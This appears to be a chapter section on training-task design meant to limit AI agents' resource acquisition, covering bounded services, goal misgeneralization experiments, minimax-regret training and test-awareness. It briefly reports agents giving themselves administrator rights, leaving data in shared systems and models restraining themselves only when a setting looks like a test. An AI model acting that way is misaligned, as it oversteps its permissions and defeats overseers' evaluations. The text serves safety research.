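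## Choosing training tasks to limit acquisition

A developer who wants to limit how much an agent prepares can either narrow or widen the range of its training tasks. The developer can keep the tasks so narrow that acquiring general-purpose means is never rewarded, or add tasks in which acquiring more doesn't help or lowers the reward, so that the agent learns when to stop.

### Keeping the agent to bounded tasks

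*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as translating a book or designing a machine part, instead of one agent with far-reaching goals. Each service performs a bounded task, one whose objective is limited in space, time and scope. Gathering resources for the long term would waste effort on such a task, so optimization should remove the habit. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers because designing a machine well for one purpose rules out much that serves others.

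This is close to the incentive claim but adds a condition. Drexler expects optimization to have this effect when the objective penalizes resource use and unwanted side effects. The penalties need not match the real costs. Developers could, for example, penalize computing time heavily to discourage an agent from planning beyond its task. This amounts to choosing c in the test for a single item of preparation, and it handles the case where a box of forty fuses takes no longer to pick up than a box of two.

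The charge also discourages useful hedging. In the broader mix of repairs, where money nets 6 and tools A and B together net 5, an extra charge of more than 1 on money would lead the robot to take the two tools instead. It would then fail on the one call in ten that involves demand C.

Drexler's approach allows for systems with broad knowledge. A good translation system has to know something about sport, chemistry and human motives, and developers train it on large collections of general text, but it only turns one text into another. An agent with a web browser and a command line can act on what it knows in many other ways. Drexler warns that systems with flexible, human-like skills in the physical world or in human affairs carry special risks.

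He also suggests supplying some capabilities from outside. If a system trains with access to an efficient outside resource, it has little reason to develop that capability itself, and developers can see when it uses the resource. A maintenance robot could ask a purchasing office to buy a spare part, so it would never need a credit card, and every purchase would leave a record. Developers can also prevent a system from remembering anything between tasks. That precaution is incomplete if agents can leave things in a shared system, as OpenAI's agents did with administrator access.

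Drexler expected efficient systems to lack abilities unrelated to their task, but the language models that are best at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, *On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025). A likely reason is that developers pay for a general model once and then use it for thousands of tasks, so the unrelated abilities add little to the cost of each task.

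*AGI safety from first principles* (Richard Ngo, 2020) contrasts two approaches to building AI. In a task-based approach, developers optimize a system for each task separately, much as engineers had to design each use of electricity. In a generalization-based approach, a system learns from broad experience and then takes on new tasks with little or no specific training, as the language model GPT-3 did. Ngo doubted that the task-based approach would work for every kind of job. Running a company, for instance, provides too little feedback for a system to learn it by repeated practice. Narrow training therefore suits a robot that repairs leaks all day better than it suits a general office assistant, whose developers want its skills, though perhaps not its acquisition, to transfer well beyond its training tasks.

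### Whether a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. Their networks classified strings of 0s and 1s by whether certain positions contained an even or odd number of 1s. Each of four simple tasks used a separate set of four positions. A composite task combined all four sets, so the network had to classify strings by 16 positions among 64.

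Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite task alone and another 40 on an equal mix of all five tasks. Of the networks trained on the mix, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, usually in a tenth of that number. None of the networks trained on the composite task alone learned it. The researchers suggest that the successful networks first worked out the four simple answers and then combined them, which is much easier than finding a pattern over 16 positions directly. Results from networks with only one hidden layer support this explanation. These networks have less room to build one step on another, and they learned more slowly, with 19 out of 40 succeeding.

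The researchers call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need to train on general text. The extra training that helped was also closely related to the skill, because the simple tasks were components of it. Similarly, a repair robot might need practice with valves before it could fix a boiler, but that would not imply that it needs practice with credit cards. Some jobs, however, may have components that are useful for many other purposes. For example, a software agent that has to deploy a large program may first have to learn how to rent a server and log in to it.

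Developers could instead train a broad system and remove the skills they don't want. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of these tasks, then deleted neurons that mattered little to the family they wanted to keep. The two skills often shared neurons. Even after the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training on that skill often restored some of the unwanted one. Results varied between networks. Deletion worked better after extra training with a penalty that pushed the network to use fewer neurons. In the example they describe in detail, deletion after this training removed the unwanted skill robustly.

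Deleting a skill to limit acquisition may remove too much or too little. An agent that could not use passwords would not collect them, but it would be useless for many jobs. If it could still use a password when a task required one, it would keep the skill it needs to collect others.

### The price of doing without

tailcalled (2022), in *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, makes a broader objection to keeping an agent away from general-purpose means. The writer, who uses a pseudonym, argues that general intelligence exists only because different problems share subtasks. A method for classifying one particular image is almost worthless, while a method for classifying images has many uses. Acquiring resources is one of these shared subtasks, and an AI system that can earn money on its own sounds more useful than one that can't. In tailcalled's view, people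 want this behaviour, and the difficulty is to direct it. In the comments, the user leogao draws the conclusion that attempts to avoid instrumental convergence will probably fail because they remove what makes a general system useful.

In the maintenance robot example, the reward lost by forbidding money depends on the mix of repairs. In the narrow mix, where tool A alone is the best choice, the ban does not reduce the net reward. In the broader mix, it reduces the net reward from 6 to 5, and with ten equally likely demands, where no tool is worth acquiring, from 6 to 0. The less predictable the demands, the more reward a ban may sacrifice, and the stronger the commercial pressure to lift it would be.

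Erik Jenner replies in the same discussion that needing some resources does not justify unlimited acquisition. For example, an AI system developing nanotechnology needs experiments and computing power. Preventing people from ever switching it off might raise its chance of success, but people do not want that extra success. tailcalled answers that "limiting power-seeking" is a poor starting point because it names only what to avoid, and that developers would do better to work out which kinds of power-seeking they object to. An agent could also control a great deal and still choose not to use it against the people it serves.

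Jenner's distinction seems more useful for choosing training tasks, because a task can reward the first unit of money and penalize the third. tailcalled's answer still matters when the objection is to how an agent obtains something rather than how much it obtains, as when it steals a single credential.

### Cases that separate two goals

Training can teach a limit only if some episodes distinguish an agent that respects it from one that does not. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues already varied the obstacles and enemies from level to level, but they always put the coin at the end during training. More such levels could make an agent better at running and jumping, but they could not separate reaching the coin from reaching the end.

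The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin in new levels, even though running to the end was still rewarded in the other 98%. Larger shares helped more. A large amount of other variety in the levels had not produced this improvement.

A second experiment was less encouraging. In a maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that at first always lay in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agents improved as the area grew, but they kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide. Agents may therefore learn less from small departures from the usual pattern than from a few striking ones.

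### When such cases are too rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare cases may fail to correct an agent's goal. It compares the true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is one situation, such as a particular maze. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than an amount C.

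Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it produces a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal throughout deployment and falls short of the best possible true reward there by more than βC.

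The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal in every level. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the permitted error ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. If α and ε are both 0.01, C is 0.5 and β is 0.9, the policy loses on average at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

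The result extends the earlier comparison of four robots that score equally in training to policies that score almost equally, since imperfect training can fail to distinguish them too. It shows that training can produce the wrong policy, but does not show that this is likely. The theorem also does not establish how many distinguishing levels would be enough, though the same arithmetic gives part of the answer. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level has an average loss of more than αC, so training to within ε rules it out once αC is at least ε.

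This condition makes surplus hard to discourage when it wastes little reward. If ε is 0.01 and the wrong goal halves the reward, 2% of levels are enough. If a surplus wastes only 5% of the reward, 20% of levels are needed, and if it wastes none, no share is enough. Developers could make surplus reduce the reward more in these episodes, but this might also discourage sensible reserves.

### Training on the worst cases

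Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing what training optimizes. The regret of a policy in a level is the best reward possible there minus the reward the policy earns. An adversary, which is a second part of the training program, looks for the mix of levels that gives the current policy the highest average regret. The agent then trains to reduce that regret. The objective, called minimax expected regret, is

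minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ)

where Λ is any distribution over the available levels and G is the policy's average regret on it. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret is high in exactly those levels, so the adversary selects more of them.

Their second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the best on this objective earns within ε of the highest possible true reward in deployment, whatever the share of distinguishing levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret. Any policy within ε of the best therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret in deployment cannot be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution.

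When an agent has to hedge because it doesn't know which task it has, Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee must allow for the regret that no single policy can avoid. The objective may also encourage hedging. Suppose the maintenance robot could face demand A, B or C. Taking only the matching tool always nets 8, so taking money, which nets 6 whatever the demand, has a regret of 2. Taking only tool A has no regret if A arises, but otherwise nets −2, for a regret of 10. Taking all three tools nets 4, for a regret of 4.

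If task A arises in nine calls out of ten, ordinary training would favour tool A alone. Minimax regret still favours money, because the adversary can choose tasks B and C as often as it likes, even though they are rare. A method that corrects mistaken goals may therefore also make general-purpose means such as money more attractive to an agent that is unsure of its task.

### Keys and chests again

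Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the approach in three maze games. In most training levels, the cheese was in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third was a new version of the keys and chests game. Most of its training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained some agents without distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels.

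With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the key game and the corner game pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. In the dish game, an α of 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that helped in CoinRun is not a general rule. The size of the loss doesn't explain every difference between games either, because a mouse that ignores cheese loses its reward in both cheese games.

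To calculate regret, the training program needs the best possible score in a level. In some experiments, the researchers used a program that solved each maze exactly. In others, they estimated the best score as the agent's highest score so far in that level. They combined both approaches with two adversaries, one of which replays levels with high estimated regret. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also makes random changes to those levels and keeps the changed versions if their estimated regret is high.

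With exact scores, ACCEL led to the intended behaviour in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. With estimated scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. An agent is unlikely to open all the chests by chance when there are only three, so the program underestimated the best possible score in those levels and selected too few of them. The key game is the closest of the three to surplus preparation, and few real tasks allow a program to calculate the best possible score exactly.

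Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train agents in distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward in those levels favours the true goal. When training included no distinguishing levels, the methods had nothing to select. ACCEL could overcome this only when its random changes could create such levels. For language-model agents, the equivalent would be a training program that can place spare money or unneeded credentials in a simulated workplace.

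The requirement for a correct reward may be harder to meet. One of OpenAI's training tasks, for example, rewarded an agent for giving itself administrator rights. If a program estimated regret from the highest score so far, a single agent that did this would set the standard for the task. Agents that stayed within their permissions would then appear to have high regret, and the program would keep giving them the task until they learned to break the rules. Selecting the hardest cases strengthens the effect of a reward, whether or not the reward is correct.

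### Restraint that looks like a test

Herd (2026), in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, proposes something similar for language models, without a formal method. He compares it to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two or six, or on a familiar design in unfamiliar light. Developers could therefore widen alignment training to cover more kinds of decisions and more settings in which they arise.

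Herd's examples include a user who argues persuasively that the model should help copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) outside its developer's control. He would make such cases a small proportion of training, because most training has to serve ordinary uses. A similar approach to acquisition would offer agents many kinds of resources they don't need, from spare passwords to unspent budgets, in many kinds of jobs.

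He expects this to help only alongside other methods, and he thinks it could backfire. Most of a model's training might reward ruthless power-seeking, while a final stage teaches it to describe itself as a helpful assistant that never seeks power. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and conclude that its self-description was wrong. Cases that teach restraint should therefore be consistent with what the rest of training rewards.

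A reader replied that, as far as they understood, Anthropic had already done what Herd suggests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more aware of being tested. Herd accepted this and called it bad news. The exchange includes no measurements, so it does not show how much of the awareness came from this training. But the mechanism is plausible, because examples of restraint that share an artificial style could produce a policy that holds back only when that style is present, much as training under one label did in the experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues.

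Herd's remedy is to make the settings more varied. But when another reader asked which dimensions of a language task are relevant and how anyone would identify them, Herd replied that he did not know and doubted that anyone else did. He added that training for honesty might teach only a narrower idea, such as honesty when someone can check.

Acquisition may be easier to disguise than the dramatic decisions in his examples. An agent fixing an ordinary software fault could find a password it doesn't need in a settings file. Nothing in the episode has to suggest that the password matters. The scoring program could deduct a little if the agent copies it. In other episodes, it could deduct for taking over an unused account or taking money left in a budget. The episodes would need to vary, or the agent might learn only to leave passwords in settings files alone.

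### What the added tasks reward

Unpredictable repairs make money more valuable to the maintenance robot, but adding other tasks can give it reasons to leave money behind or to stop.

| Tasks the developer adds | What training then rewards |
|---|---|
| New repairs that each need a different tool, with no warning | Carrying money in more situations |
| Repairs that a reliable note identifies in advance | Reading the note, taking the matching tool and leaving the money |
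| Repairs that need one purchase, with more money available at a small cost | Taking one unit of money and no more |
| Calls that continue after the repair, with a cost for further gathering | Stopping when the repair is done |

These effects need not cancel out. Suppose a tenth of calls in the broader mix come with a note. A robot that always takes money nets 6 on every call. One that reads the notes nets 8 on those calls and 6 on the rest, for an average of 6.2. It has learned to leave money behind when it knows the demand, and it is just as prepared when it doesn't. But the difference is only 0.2, so training that stops short of the best policy could fail to teach the robot to use the notes. If half the calls had notes, the difference would be 1.

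The last two kinds of task address transfer in quantity and scope. Evidence on transfer in kind is missing, because the researchers trained and tested restraint in the key game with the same sort of key. An agent that learns to leave spare keys may still take spare credentials, and the results of Slutzky and colleagues suggest that precautions can transfer less well than the ability to do a task. Adding money to the training tasks to teach the agent to limit how much it takes would also give it practice in obtaining money.

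If a robot will never need to buy anything, leaving money out of its training means it doesn't practice acquiring money, and little is lost. An office agent that will handle passwords every day needs to train with them, so it gets practice acquiring them anyway. If every password in that training opens something the agent needs, then, like an agent that never saw a useless key, it gets no practice leaving unneeded ones alone.
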